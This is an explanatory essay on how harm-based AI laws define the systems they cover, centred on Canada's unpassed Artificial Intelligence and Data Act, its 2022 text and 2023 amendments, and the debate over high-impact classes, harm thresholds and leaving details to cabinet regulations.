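# How AI laws based on harm define the systems they cover, and whether they can reach frontier models

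## What is a harm-based AI law, and why does so much depend on its definitions?

A harm-based AI law regulates AI systems because of the harm their use may cause. Under such a law, a company selling software that screens job applicants may have to test it for bias, keep records and report failures, while a company selling a chess program has no duties. The best-known example is the European Union's AI Act, which took effect in August 2024. Legislators in Canada, Brazil and South Korea modelled their own bills on it, according to *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (Park, 2023). Park prefers the approach more common in the United States and Britain, where separate rules govern separate uses, such as a transport regulator's rules for driverless cars and a medical regulator's rules for diagnostic software. Those regulators already have defined areas of responsibility, but a single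 law for all of AI has to set its own scope through its definitions. A system that falls outside them escapes the law's duties, however dangerous it is.

Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, or AIDA, shows the difficulty unusually clearly. The government introduced it in June 2022 as Part 3 of Bill C-27, a larger bill mostly about privacy, and it never became law. Its main duties fell on "high-impact systems". Anyone responsible for such a system would have had to identify, assess and mitigate the risks of harm from its use, and to notify a minister if it caused "material harm". *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27* (Charland, Savoie and van den Berg, 2022) explains that a court could have fined a company that broke these rules up to $10 million or 3% of its global revenue, whichever was greater. But the bill left the criteria for a high-impact system to be written later. The Canadian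 law firm Blakes described AIDA's approach as "harm-based" and its high-impact systems as "yet-to-be-defined". A company reading the bill in 2022 therefore could not tell whether these rules would apply to its product.

### The three steps of a scope clause

A statute's scope clause defines what the statute applies to. In a harm-based AI law, a firm must use this clause to determine first whether its product is an AI system, then whether it belongs to a class of systems subject to the law's duties, and finally which harms the firm must assess or prevent.

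The first step, deciding whether software counts as AI, has no clear answer. The law firm Linklaters, in *EU – Guidance on "AI systems"*, gives two easy cases: AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is an AI system, and the old arcade game Frogger is not. Much complex software falls between the two, with no clear dividing line. Many legislators have defined AI badly or not at all. Weitzelt (2025), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, examined one hundred definitions from sixty-two jurisdictions and international bodies. A quarter of the jurisdictions use definitions that would count a sundial as AI, and another third have no definition.

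A definition of AI that includes a sundial does little harm if the second step is narrow, because a sundial would not be on a list of high-risk systems. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, makes a similar point about the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, calling its definition of AI an "empty shell". In Schuett's reading, the proposal's scope depended mainly on two annexes, one listing technical methods and the other listing high-risk uses. Wrongly excluding a dangerous product at the first step does more damage, because the firm then never reaches the second.

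The second step identifies the regulated class, which the EU calls "high-risk" and AIDA called "high-impact". Most of the cost of a harm-based law depends on this step, and most of the debate is about it.

At the third step the word "harm" sets the content of the duty. Suppose a hiring tool is in the regulated class. Its operator still needs to know whether to look for lost income, distress, discrimination, or some wider effect on the labour market. Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, sorts such effects into three kinds, using a biased facial recognition system to illustrate each:

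- Individual harm is damage to an identifiable person, such as a person of colour whom the system leads the police to treat unfairly.
- Collective harm is damage to the interests of a group, here all the people of colour whom the system disfavours, and Smuha treats it as the sum of what the members suffer.
- Societal harm is damage to an interest that everyone shares, such as living in a society that treats its citizens equally, and it reaches people whom the system never scans.

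AIDA defined harm only as harm to an individual, so an operator could have complied fully without considering a system's effect on, for example, the fairness of an election.

### Three ways to pick out the class

The most familiar method is to define systems by their use. Software that ranks job applicants is covered in the EU because employment is on its list of uses. Park's summary of that list also includes biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, credit scoring, law enforcement and border control. A firm that knows what its product is for can check whether that use is listed.

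Legislators can also define which systems a law covers by their degree of impact. Schuett compares two virtual assistants, one that reminds people of their friends' birthdays and one that can buy things for them. A list of uses might well put both in the same category, but only the second can spend its owner's money. A test of impact can separate them without mentioning assistants. The EU's data protection law already contains such a test, since it gives people rights over automated decisions with a legal or "similarly significant" effect on them.

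The remaining method is to define which systems a law covers by properties of the model or its developer. A model is the trained component inside an AI product, and the system is the product built around it. A general-purpose model can be used for many tasks, including ones its developer did not plan. The model behind a chatbot, for example, may help one person with a recipe and another with a tax return, so its developer cannot say what it is for. Frontier models are the general-purpose models at or near the highest current level of capability. Legislators can cover them based on how much computation went into training, what the model can do in tests, or how large the company is, regardless of how the model is eventually used.

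Real statutes mix these methods. The EU lists uses but, as Park also describes, exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. A firm whose product is on the list may therefore still have to judge its impact.

### What a definition has to do

A good legal definition covers what is dangerous and leaves out what is not. Firms can apply it in advance with information they already have, and it lasts as the technology changes. Schuett splits these aims into six requirements and traces each to its source in European or American law. The requirements do not all have the same force. The EU's treaties forbid measures that go further than their objectives need, so a definition that includes harmless products is open to legal challenge. A vague definition is also open to challenge, because the US Supreme Court held in 1926 that a statute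 violates due process if people of common intelligence "must necessarily guess at its meaning". Flexibility, which helps a definition last, is only good legislative practice in Schuett's account.

Schuett then scored the existing definitions of AI, and three narrower ways of setting the scope, against the six requirements. The narrower ways set the scope by technical method (such as reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards), by application (such as facial recognition), or by capability (such as the ability to move physical objects). Schuett calls the scoring of the AI definitions subjective, and the scoring of the three narrower approaches is surely subjective too.

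| Does the definition meet the requirement? | "AI" | Technical method | Application | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out what needs no rules | No | No | Yes | No |
| Takes in everything that does | No | No | No | No |
| Precise | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Understandable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Practicable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flexible | Yes | Unknown | Debatable | Yes |

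None of these definitions reliably covers every dangerous system, as the row with four failures shows. Several define AI as a system that achieves goals, so a driverless car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians would fall outside them because it works badly. Narrower definitions miss dangerous systems because danger rarely comes from one feature alone. They also cover harmless systems. Reinforcement learning is used in harmless game-playing programs, and a vending machine moves physical objects just as an industrial robot does.

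Schuett's remedy is to combine elements, as in a rule for facial recognition systems that are used by police and based on supervised learning (a method in which a program learns from labelled examples). This makes the rule more precise, but each added element also excludes some systems. The rule would not cover a police force whose facial recognition used another method, even though the people it misidentified would be no better off.

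Schuett argues that leaving judges to define "AI" only changes who has to solve the problem. Courts often interpret imprecise words, but some words are vaguer than others, and Schuett considers "AI" among the vaguest. Judges also clarify terms such as "AI" or "high-impact" only when someone brings a case, and a firm deciding today whether to run an expensive assessment cannot wait for that.

The aims conflict even in a simple case. Suppose legislators are worried about hiring software that discriminates, and write a rule for "systems that use supervised learning to rank job applicants". A vendor's engineers can easily tell whether it applies. But a vendor that switches to another method escapes the rule even if its product is no fairer, and software that decides whom to promote was never covered. So the legislators try "systems likely to have a significant effect on a person's livelihood".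 This wording covers promotion software, applies whatever method a vendor uses, and could stand for decades. But the maker of a program for allocating shifts in a restaurant can't tell whether it is covered, and adding detail to make that clear brings back the gaps in the first version.

The Carnegie Endowment (2022), a think tank, describes the same trade-off in definitions of AI itself. Definitions that compare machines with humans are vague, but they have remained usable despite dramatic changes in how researchers build AI. Definitions that specify technical capabilities give lawyers more precision but go out of date quickly. Schuett is more hopeful about capability-based definitions, as the table shows. They probably disagree about how narrowly to draw them. A definition based on whether a system "can move physical objects" will not go out of date, but one based on what the best image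 recognition software could do in 2022 would have been obsolete within months.

### Statutes, regulations and the path of a Canadian bill

Legislators can try to escape this conflict by putting broad, lasting words in the statute and leaving regulations to "flesh out" the details, as a UBC Library guide for law students puts it. A government can change regulations more quickly than a statute. A statute is an Act that Parliament passes. Regulations are rules made under a power that an Act delegates, most often to the Governor in Council, which is the federal cabinet acting formally.

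Regulations have the force of law, and according to the Government of Canada's *Regulations* page they can include definitions and exemptions, so they can determine who has duties under an Act. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Making Federal Acts and Regulations* lists legal examination, registration and publication among the requirements for making them. Regulations must also stay within the power that the Act grants, but they do not need a new vote on a bill. Under AIDA, as Charland and colleagues explain, cabinet would have set the criteria for high-impact systems by regulation and chosen the day on which each part of the Act came into force.

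The statute itself goes through a longer process. At first reading, a minister introduces the bill without debate. At second reading, members of the House of Commons debate its general principle but cannot yet amend the text. A committee then hears witnesses and goes through the bill clause by clause, and most rewriting happens at this stage. According to the House of Commons' *Amending Bills at Committee and Report Stages*, the vote at second reading normally fixes the bill's principle and scope, and the committee may not accept an amendment that contradicts that principle or goes beyond that scope. The bill then goes to report stage, where the whole House can make further changes, and to third reading. The Senate follows a similar process, and once both chambers have approved the same text, royal assent makes it law.

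Bill C-27 never got past committee. The Parliament of Canada's *C-27, 44th Parliament, 1st session* (2022) shows that the House approved the bill in principle at second reading on 24 April 2023, and that the committee, INDU, held 34 meetings on it between September 2023 and September 2024. The Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry (2023) sent the committee the full text of the government's amendments, including new provisions on high-impact and general-purpose systems, in a letter dated 28 November. This was seven months after second reading and two months after the committee began hearing witnesses. The bill died when the parliamentary session ended on 6 January 2025.

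## How did Canada's bill define harm and high-impact systems?

The government's November 2023 amendments replaced AIDA's definition of "high-impact", which determined who had the main duties. They did not change the definition of "harm", which determined what those parties had to look for. Critics objected to both decisions.

### The 2022 text

According to Charland and colleagues, the 2022 text defined "harm" to cover injury to an individual's body or mind, damage to property that an individual owns, and financial loss that an individual suffers. A job applicant who loses wages because a hiring tool wrongly rejected her has suffered harm under this definition, but an employer that loses money because the tool picked the wrong people has not. The word "person" would have covered the employer, because the bill defined it to include partnerships, trusts and other legal entities, but the definition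 of harm used "individual" instead. *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice, 2023) reproduces both definitions.

The bill's definition of harm set no minimum, so as written, a ten-dollar loss was harm. Other clauses used stronger terms. The duty to notify the minister applied to "material harm", and the statement of purpose mentioned "serious harm". But Charland and colleagues point out that the bill defined neither term, and that regulations would have defined "material harm".

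Firms also had to look for "biased output", meaning content, decisions, recommendations or predictions that treated an individual worse than others, without justification, on a ground of discrimination in the Canadian Human Rights Act, such as race or sex. Indirect discrimination and discrimination on a combination of grounds both counted. Output meant to reduce a group's disadvantage did not, so an employer could have used a tool to find more disabled applicants. The term covered cases that "harm" would miss. For example, if a screening tool ranked a woman lower because of her sex, its output would be biased even if she lost no money because she would not have got the job anyway, and even if she never learned what happened.

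The Government of Canada's *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)*, a policy paper from March 2023, explains the words "without justification" using the example of a lender. Income often correlates with race and gender, but it is also relevant to whether someone can repay a loan. A lending system may therefore take income into account, as long as it doesn't use income as a stand-in for race or amplify the correlation between income and race.

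The 2022 definition of a high-impact system referred only to criteria "established in regulations". Once those regulations existed, a firm would have had to assess its own system against them and keep a record of its reasons. The companion document listed the main factors that the government would consider in writing the criteria:

- evidence that the system could harm health and safety or adversely affect human rights, whether through its intended purpose or through unintended consequences
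- the severity of the potential harms
- the scale of use
- the harms that have already occurred
- how far people are unable, for practical or legal reasons, to opt out
- whether the people affected are at a disadvantage because of their age or their economic or social circumstances
- how well another law already regulates the risks

These factors came closer to a test of impact than anything in the bill itself, but they had no weights or cut-off, so a firm could not use them to work out for certain whether its system was high-impact. The companion document also named four kinds of system that interested the government: tools that screen people for jobs or services such as credit, biometric systems, systems that influence behaviour on a large scale (such as content recommendation), and systems critical to health and safety (such as driverless cars and hospital triage). A firm that made one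 of these had good reason to expect duties. Other firms would have had to wait for the regulations, which the government expected to take at least two years after the bill passed.

### The 2023 amendments

In the minister's letter to INDU, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the minister's department, explained that the most consistent request from stakeholders and members of Parliament had been for more clarity. The amendments responded with a list. A system would be high-impact if at least one of its intended uses "may reasonably be concluded to fall within a class of uses" in a schedule, which is a list attached to the Act. Cabinet could later change the schedule by regulation. It began with seven classes:

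1. Employment: decisions about recruitment, hiring, pay, promotion, training, dismissal and similar matters.
2. Services: decisions about whether to provide services to an individual, of what type, at what cost and in what order of priority.
3. Biometrics: identifying people from biometric information, except to confirm their identity with their consent, and assessing their behaviour or state of mind.
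4. Online content: moderating or ranking what people see on platforms such as search engines and social media.
5. Health care and emergency services, apart from uses that the Food and Drugs Act already treats as those of a medical device.
6. Courts and administrative bodies: making a determination about an individual who is a party to proceedings.
7. Policing: helping peace officers to enforce the law.

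Discrimination was the main reason for the list. The department justified the employment and services classes by the long history of discrimination in both, including "red-lining", in which firms withhold services from people because of their neighbourhood. It also mentioned bias in justifying the biometric, court and policing classes. It included online content, however, because of broad and cumulative effects on society, while accepting that bias in ranking might have no immediate effect on anyone's "health, well-being, or livelihood".

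The definitions of harm and biased output, however, are the same in the marked-up bill by Austin and colleagues as they were in 2022. They fit the online content class badly. A social media company would have had duties because of its effect on society, but would have had to mitigate only the risks of biased output and of harm to individuals. The amended bill also required an assessment of "adverse impacts", an undefined term that may be broader than harm, but the duty to mitigate still covered only harm and biased output.

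The list also differed from the companion document's four kinds of system. It added courts and policing, but none of its seven classes covers driverless cars, which the companion document had named as critical to health and safety. The Motor Vehicle Safety Act may explain the omission, since the companion document lists it among the laws that already apply to uses of AI.

### Four products under both texts

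How much did the list settle? The table gives the likely answers for four products, assuming that each one counts as an AI system.

| Product | High-impact under the 2022 text? | High-impact under the 2023 text? |
|---|---|---|
| Résumé screener | Almost certainly, once regulations existed | Yes |
| Hospital appointment scheduler | Unclear | Probably |
| Grammar checker for schools | Probably not | No, unless its maker adds a listed use |
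| General chatbot | Unclear | Only if a listed use is an intended use |

It was a little unclear which products counted as AI systems. The 2022 definition covered systems that process data using machine learning "or another technique". Fasken's *Bill C-27* (2023), a bulletin from a Canadian law firm, warned that this wording could cover software that people do not normally regard as AI. The 2023 definition required a system to make inferences using a model. A résumé screener trained on past hiring decisions does this, but a filter that discards every application without a driving licence arguably does not, even though the people it rejects lose just as much. The scope of the word "model" is also unclear. Fasken notes that the amendments defined "machine learning model" but did not use that term in the definition of an AI system.

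In 2022, the maker of a résumé screener could have guessed that it would count as high-impact, but could not have known. The companion document began its list of systems of interest with screening for services and jobs, and cited a tool at a large multinational company that discriminated against women when it shortlisted candidates. Applicants usually cannot opt out, and they have less power than the employer. Only the last of the seven factors weighed against counting the screener as high-impact, because human rights law already forbids discrimination in hiring. Even so, the companion document noted that people may never discover that a biased system rejected them. In 2023, the first class of high-impact systems explicitly included recruitment and hiring. The maker still could not tell exactly what it would have to do, because regulations would supply the details of most duties.

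The hospital scheduler is harder to classify. The companion document mentioned triage, in which staff decide which patients to treat first, but not booking. A program that gives the next free slot to the next caller can do little damage, but one that predicts which patients will miss their appointments and double-books their slots might delay care mainly for poorer patients. The factors would probably have put these two programs in different categories, but both would be high-impact under the 2023 text because they are used in "matters relating to health care". A scheduler that decides who goes first would also fall into the services class, which covers the prioritization of services. The department's examples for the health class were emergency triage and health advice over the internet, so it may not have meant to include booking.

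The exception for medical devices makes this result stranger. The class would cover a hospital's booking software but not diagnostic software that counts as a medical device, because Health Canada already regulates such devices. A hospital that built its own scheduler and used it only within one province might have fallen outside AIDA entirely, because the Act applied only to international and interprovincial trade.

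The grammar checker would probably not have been high-impact under either text. Some of the 2022 factors apply, since its users are children and a school may require them to use it, but the potential harm is slight. The 2023 list did not include education. But if the maker added a feature that used pupils' errors to decide which of them should receive extra tutoring, the product would fall into the services class, because it would help determine whether to provide a service to an individual.

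Whether a general chatbot was high-impact under the 2022 text depended on which factors the regulations emphasised. The factors included scale of use, which is large for chatbots, and unintended consequences. But most people can choose not to use a chatbot, and none of the government's four kinds of system described one. The 2023 text put chatbots into a new category, "general-purpose systems", with its own duties. A chatbot could also be high-impact, but only if one of its *intended* uses was on the list.

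The word "intended" leaves a lot of room for argument. People ask chatbots about their symptoms, and employers paste in résumés to have them ranked, but a provider could say it intended neither use. The department expected many providers to take measures to prevent high-impact uses, and said that a provider that did intend such a use would have to meet both sets of duties. It did not explain what would happen to a provider that tolerated such a use without intending it. The phrase "may reasonably be concluded" suggests that a disclaimer would not be enough if, for example, the company's advertisements showed a recruiter using the product. Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models, asked INDU to change the bill so that a system could be general-purpose or high-impact but not both.

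The amendments included a way to resolve some of these doubts. The AI and Data Commissioner, the official who would enforce the Act, could order a firm to hand over its assessment of whether its system was high-impact. The Commissioner then had to state in writing, with reasons, whether they agreed. But the process began with the Commissioner's order, so a firm that wanted a ruling before launch could not count on getting one.

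### Domain or degree of impact?

Gillian Hadfield, a law professor at the University of Toronto, used the scheduler and the grammar checker as examples in a brief to INDU, *Submission to the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology* (2023). The brief responded to the seven classes as the minister had first outlined them that October. Hadfield wanted Parliament to pass AIDA quickly, but thought that defining high-impact systems by domain would cover both too much and too little.

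A class defined by domain can cover too much. Hadfield accepted that scheduling software could affect patients, but did not think it "obviously high impact". Software that makes important treatment decisions with little oversight from doctors could well be high impact, but a class for health care includes both. A list of domains can also cover too little. Canada's list left out education, although replacing teachers with chatbots could damage pupils' development, especially if only some pupils lose their teachers. Adding education would bring in grammar checkers as well as chatbot tutors.

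Hadfield also suspected that lists reflect what has been in the news. The draft EU list included credit scoring, which had attracted a lot of publicity, but not housing, which had attracted less. Legislators can add a missing class later, although each addition is likely to cause a dispute. Hadfield considered excessive coverage harder to correct, and saw it as the core reason to avoid listing domains altogether. The proposed alternative was to attach duties only to systems that could in fact have a high impact, in any sector.

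In testimony to INDU that openparliament.ca reproduces, a witness supported the same approach by comparing it to tort law, under which people sue for injuries. Malpractice law, the witness said, depends on how large an effect someone could have in a given context, and does not treat everything in health care as high-impact. The comparison only partly holds, because a court decides a malpractice case after an injury, with evidence about what happened, while AIDA would have required a firm to judge its product's impact before selling it. Much as under the 2022 text, the maker of the scheduler would have a sensible question to answer but no reliable way to answer it.

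*Submission to the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology* contains a partial remedy, which Hadfield calls "safe harbours". The government would publish time-limited guidelines, and a firm that followed them would be temporarily free from liability. A lender, for example, might be protected if it could show that its system was equally accurate across a defined set of demographic groups. Following the guidelines would not settle whether a firm's system is high-impact, but the firm would have less need to know. Safe harbours work best where there is already something to measure, such as accuracy in lending. It is harder to see what the guideline for a chatbot tutor would be.

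Another witness, the lawyer Carole Piovesan, thought the label was misleading. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, she told the committee that the amendment described "a system used in a high-impact context" rather than a high-impact system. This seems right, and it explains much of the dispute. The government had chosen domains where decisions matter a great deal to people, without requiring that the AI contribute much to those decisions.

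The minister's letter of 28 November, sent three weeks after Hadfield's brief, kept the seven classes. To address the problem of covering too much, the department said that duties would vary with risk within a class, and that a low-risk use would need "correspondingly minimal mitigation effort". The scheduler would therefore be high-impact in law, but its maker would have little to do. For systems the classes missed, the department relied on cabinet's power to add classes. The chatbot tutor would still have been outside the classes at the outset. Unless it was also a general-purpose system, the amended bill's only direct requirement for it would have been that pupils be told they were talking to a machine, a rule that applied to any AI system that people might mistake for a human.

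### The missing threshold

In March 2024 the Canadian Chamber of Commerce (2024) complained to INDU that the list of uses was "not linked to any associated harms or materiality threshold". A materiality threshold is a minimum level of seriousness below which a rule does not apply. Cohere was also concerned that a firm in one of the classes would bear the full set of duties even if its activities created no material risk of harm.

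The Canadian Chamber of Commerce identified many trivial systems that the classes might cover. "Services" might include home maintenance and entertainment. A headset that tracks a player's hands might be assessing "behaviour", and a camera that copies a user's mouth movements onto an avatar might be assessing a "state of mind". A company's internal software for prioritizing customer data might count as an "online communications platform". A court could well reject some of these readings, but nothing in the schedule clearly rules them out.

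The Chamber's remedies are less convincing because some would also exclude important cases. It wanted the employment class to cover only systems whose decisions no human reviews. This would exclude the many résumé screeners that rank applicants and leave the final choice to a recruiter, even though a recruiter with five hundred applications may never look at the bottom of the ranking. It might also have excluded the shortlisting tool that the government had cited for discriminating against women. The Chamber also proposed limiting the services class to government services, although its own list of uses that deserve regulation included credit and insurance, which are largely private businesses.

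The technology lawyer Barry Sookman objected to the definition of harm. In a November 2023 blog post, he wrote that "any scintilla of potential harm" would be enough to trigger regulation. This was not quite right, because harm did not determine which systems were high-impact in either text. He made the point more carefully that December in a post on the full amendments. He argued that the seven classes required no risk of harm, and that adding such a requirement would achieve little because the slightest loss, perhaps even "hurt feelings", would satisfy it.

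Sookman's model for a better definition was the Canada Consumer Product Safety Act, which applies to an "unreasonable hazard" that can be expected to kill someone or damage their health. The Act shows that Canadian drafters can write a limit into a safety law, but that limit is the word "unreasonable". Any injury counts as damage to health, so the Act does not set a minimum severity either. Sookman also pointed to a draft of the EU's law that defined "significant risk" by combining severity, intensity, probability and duration. That is closer to a threshold, although a firm would still have to decide how much of each is enough.

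A threshold in the definition of "high-impact" would exempt the scheduler's maker from the law entirely if it could show that the scheduler's risks were minor, while one in the definition of "harm" would keep the maker covered but give it fewer risks to assess. The Chamber and Cohere wanted the first kind. Sookman's argument implies that a threshold for high-impact systems would be of little use unless "harm" had a minimum too.

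The definition could reasonably keep small harms. According to the companion document, a harm is more severe when it affects people broadly across a group. If a pricing system overcharged a million customers by two dollars each, every loss would be too small to meet a per-person minimum, and the definition would exclude the entire $2 million. A threshold could allow for this by counting the people affected, but neither the Chamber nor Sookman proposed wording that did so.

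The amended bill did treat serious harm separately in its rules on incidents. An operator with reasonable grounds to suspect "serious harm" would have had to investigate. If it confirmed the harm, or found that its safeguards against serious harm were not working, it would have had to report to the Commissioner and shut the system down until it had fixed the problem. The department gave death and bodily harm as examples, and said that near misses counted. But the amended bill still did not define "serious harm", so a firm whose hiring tool had caused a hundred people to lose their jobs could not have been sure whether it had to stop using the tool.

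The promise that duties would scale with risk came from an explanatory annex to the minister's letter. Both Sookman and the Chamber objected that the annex had no legal effect and did not constrain what the government could regulate. They were right about the annex, but the amendments themselves contained some proportionality. A firm had to consider its size and the risks of its system when setting up its internal policies for managing AI, and the Commissioner had to consider the size of businesses when enforcing the Act. Regulations could also treat different categories of system differently. But the main duties applied to every high-impact system. Before selling even the simplest hospital scheduler, a company would have had to assess the system's adverse impacts, establish measures against harm and bias, test those measures, build in features for human oversight, write an operating manual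 and keep records. Each task might have been quick for a low-risk product, but the regulations would have determined how much work it required.

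## Why did members of Parliament object to leaving the details to regulations?

Members of Parliament objected mainly because cabinet would write much of the law after they voted on it. The November 2023 amendments gave them a list of high-impact uses to debate, but cabinet could change that list, and most of the duties still depended on rules that nobody had drafted. AIDA's defenders answered that AI changes too fast for Parliament to write such rules itself.

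### What the bill left to cabinet

Lawyers noticed early how little the 2022 bill settled. Scassa, in *Regulating AI in Canada* in the *Canadian Bar Review*, found it "challenging to fully understand" because so many obligations would depend on regulations. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, in its commentary *Canada's proposed AI law*, described it as closer to an "authorising framework". The amendments settled more, but the marked-up bill by Austin and colleagues shows how much cabinet would still have controlled.

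| Matter | 2022 text | Text after the November 2023 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Which systems are high-impact | Cabinet sets the criteria | The Act lists seven classes, which cabinet can change |
| What firms must do | Broad duties, with the details in regulations | More specific duties, with most details still in regulations |
| Administrative penalties | Cabinet designs the scheme | No change |
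| Starting dates | Cabinet chooses them | No change |

The amended text set eight requirements that a company had to meet before it first put a high-impact system on the market. All but one, a duty to test whether the safeguards worked, referred to regulations, either directly or through another section. For instance, the company had to assess adverse impacts "in accordance with the regulations" and build in whatever human oversight features the regulations prescribed. Another requirement was to take "all measures prescribed by regulation", so cabinet could have added duties that the Act did not mention.

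The bill set the maximum fines that a court could impose. It also provided for administrative penalties, which a regulator can impose without a prosecution, but the section on these set no maximum. Cabinet would have decided almost everything about them, including which breaches could lead to one, whether each breach was minor, serious or very serious, how much a firm would pay, what defences it had and how it could appeal.

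### Section 36.1

The amendments would have added a section 36.1, under which cabinet could add, vary or delete a class of uses, or a subclass within one. Before doing so, it had to take four factors into account:

- the risk of adverse impacts on individuals, including on their health, safety and internationally recognised human rights, and on the economy or any other aspect of Canadian society
- the severity and extent of those impacts
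- the social and economic circumstances of the people who might experience them
- whether another federal or provincial law already regulated the uses adequately

Cabinet could have used this power to fix faults in the original list. It could have added education, to cover chatbot tutors, or taken appointment scheduling out of the health care class. It could also have deleted the hiring class. Section 36.1 set no threshold of risk for adding or removing a use. A court might have struck down a regulation if cabinet had ignored a factor, but it would probably not have reweighed the factors.

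In the letter to INDU, the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry presented the schedule as a familiar device, similar to those in the Transportation of Dangerous Goods Act and the Hazardous Products Act. The comparison is fair in terms of legal form, but much of what those Acts regulate has properties a laboratory can measure, such as the temperature at which a liquid catches fire. Cabinet would have had no such test for deciding whether content moderation belongs on a list of high-impact uses, so its choice would have involved more political judgment.

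### What Parliament could have done about a regulation

In the companion document, the Government of Canada said it would publish draft regulations in the *Canada Gazette*, its official newspaper, and take public comments for 60 days. MPs could have commented like anyone else, but AIDA did not require Parliament to approve the final regulations.

Parliament has some control over regulations after the government makes them. Under the Statutory Instruments Act, a joint committee of MPs and senators reviews federal regulations and can start a process in which the two chambers order the government to revoke one. The committee mainly checks whether a regulation is lawful and stays within the power granted by the Act that authorizes it. An MP who simply thought cabinet should have listed education would have got little help from the committee.

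Opposition members would have conceded more than usual by leaving the details to regulations, because the Liberal government held a minority of seats. They could outvote it on an amendment to the bill but would have had no vote on a regulation.

INDU also heard about ways to give Parliament a larger role. Barry Sookman, the lawyer who had criticised the definition of harm, described a British private member's bill under which a minister could regulate AI only with Parliament's approval and in line with principles set out in the Act. "This is genius," he said, according to Tech Newsday's *Proposed Canadian AI law 'fundamentally flawed,' Parliament told* (2023). Brian Masse, a New Democrat on the committee, later asked witnesses about a permanent joint committee of the House and Senate to oversee AI, which would have given MPs regular information about the regulations, though not necessarily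 a veto.

### The objections

At second reading on 7 March 2023, Green MP Elizabeth May complained of "a great deal of tautology" because the bill defined a high-impact system as one that met the criteria for a high-impact system in regulations that did not yet exist (speech reproduced on openparliament.ca). "When will we know what the bill means?" she asked. Regulations would eventually have given the definition content, so strictly speaking it was empty rather than circular. But MPs had to vote before knowing whether the law would cover a few kinds of product or a large part of the software industry.

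The government published its companion document six days later, on 13 March (Deeth Williams Wall, *Government of Canada Publishes a Companion Document to Artificial Intelligence and Data*). Sookman (2023), in *AIDA Companion Document overview and questions*, saw it as an attempt to calm MPs who feared that AIDA was "nothing but a shell of a bill", but thought it failed to answer the fundamental criticisms. A policy paper could not have fully answered the MPs' criticism, because it does not bind the cabinet that later makes the regulations.

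By that autumn the minister had outlined the seven classes, but some witnesses still wanted Parliament to settle the definition. On 9 November 2023 a privacy lawyer at Clark Wilson told INDU that the government's general approach to high-impact systems was sound. But the lawyer said the concept "cannot be left to further development and definition in regulations" and needed extensive consultation and parliamentary review, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca.

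Sookman went further in his opening remarks on 28 November, later published in *AIDA* (Sookman, 2023). He called the bill "an affront to Parliamentary sovereignty" and "regulation in the name of expediency with no Parliamentary control", and asked whether Parliament would next allow "fiat by regulation" for quantum computing or the climate crisis. He complained that a business could see the size of the fines but not what it would have to do to avoid them. He also objected that the same department would make the rules and enforce them, through a Commissioner who did not answer to Parliament.

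"No Parliamentary control" was an exaggeration, because the joint committee could seek to have regulations revoked. Hadfield, the law professor who had opposed defining high-impact systems by domain, also disagreed about the Commissioner. In her *Submission to the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology*, she argued that enforcing an AI law means making political trade-offs between safety and innovation, so the official responsible should answer to an elected minister. This is a reasonable argument for ministerial control over enforcement, but a weaker argument for letting ministers decide what the law covers, since MPs normally debate and amend that themselves.

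The minister released the amendments the day after Sookman testified. They addressed his complaint that the bill had no definition of "high-impact", but his points about penalties and the content of the duties still applied. MPs also kept objecting. On 5 February 2024 Rick Perkins, a Conservative from Nova Scotia, told INDU that he didn't like "giving the department a blank cheque". The transcript published by the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (2024) shows that he knew about the new schedule but worried that officials would have "total control over future development" of the rules without needing Parliament's approval.

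Perkins wanted the Act to state principles for all AI, such as transparency, much as the Canada Health Act sets out five principles for health care. Principles would have given courts and MPs a standard for judging regulations. They would have been less useful to a company trying to find out whether the law applied to it, because a principle like transparency doesn't specify which systems are covered. Perkins worried, for example, that the bill's new category of general-purpose systems might cover a company in his riding that was training AI to tell scallops from surf clams. The category almost certainly would not have covered it, because the amended bill defined general-purpose systems as ones designed for many fields and many purposes.

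Brad Vis, another Conservative, doubted that the department had the capacity to regulate AI at all. At the same meeting of the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, he pointed out that the federal government had trouble running its own payroll. His doubt matters for delegation because flexible powers are useful only if officials can use them competently and quickly.

### Two years of waiting

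According to the companion document, the government would spend six months consulting on the first regulations, twelve months drafting them and three months consulting on the drafts, then allow three more months before they took effect. AIDA would therefore have come into force at least two years after royal assent, and no sooner than 2025.

Enforcement would have taken longer. The government planned to focus on education and voluntary compliance for the first few years, and to introduce administrative penalties only once the system had "sufficiently matured". A company could have faced prosecution before then, but the government intended to give businesses ample time to adjust.

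Hadfield supported leaving the details to regulations because they are quicker to change than a statute and let a government draw on expert agencies to write technical rules. When she testified on 31 January 2024, more than 500 days had passed since the minister introduced the bill, and OpenAI had released both ChatGPT and GPT-4 in that time. She warned that the amendments would give businesses more clarity in the short term but make the law harder to adapt, because they moved important requirements into the statute.

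Perkins unintentionally supported her case. He warned against passing a bad law because Parliament takes five to ten years to return to a law it has passed. But if he was right about the delay, any list that only Parliament could change would have been badly out of date before Parliament looked at it again.

Hadfield recognised that the timetable weakens her argument. She wrote in her brief that the two-year lag would "largely" undo the benefits of a flexible law, and that later updates might be slow too. The first regulations would have taken 24 months, which is not much faster than a bill. Adding one class to the schedule should have been quicker than writing a full set of rules, but the government gave no timetable for such changes.

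Her main remedy was the safe harbour, which would have let a lender that followed the government's temporary guidelines launch its product without waiting for the full regulations. But AIDA's duties would not have applied during the two-year wait, so the lender's immediate legal risk came from other laws, such as those against discrimination. Protecting the lender from those laws would have required a broader exemption than anything in the bill, and Ottawa could not simply have suspended provincial human rights law.

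Safe harbours would have been more useful once the duties were in force but before the government had worked out the details. The bill already contained a partial one. The minister could have issued guidelines without making regulations, and a firm could have defended itself against prosecution by proving due diligence. A firm that had followed the guidelines would have had a good case. But the defence did not guarantee immunity, and cabinet would have chosen the defences against administrative penalties later.

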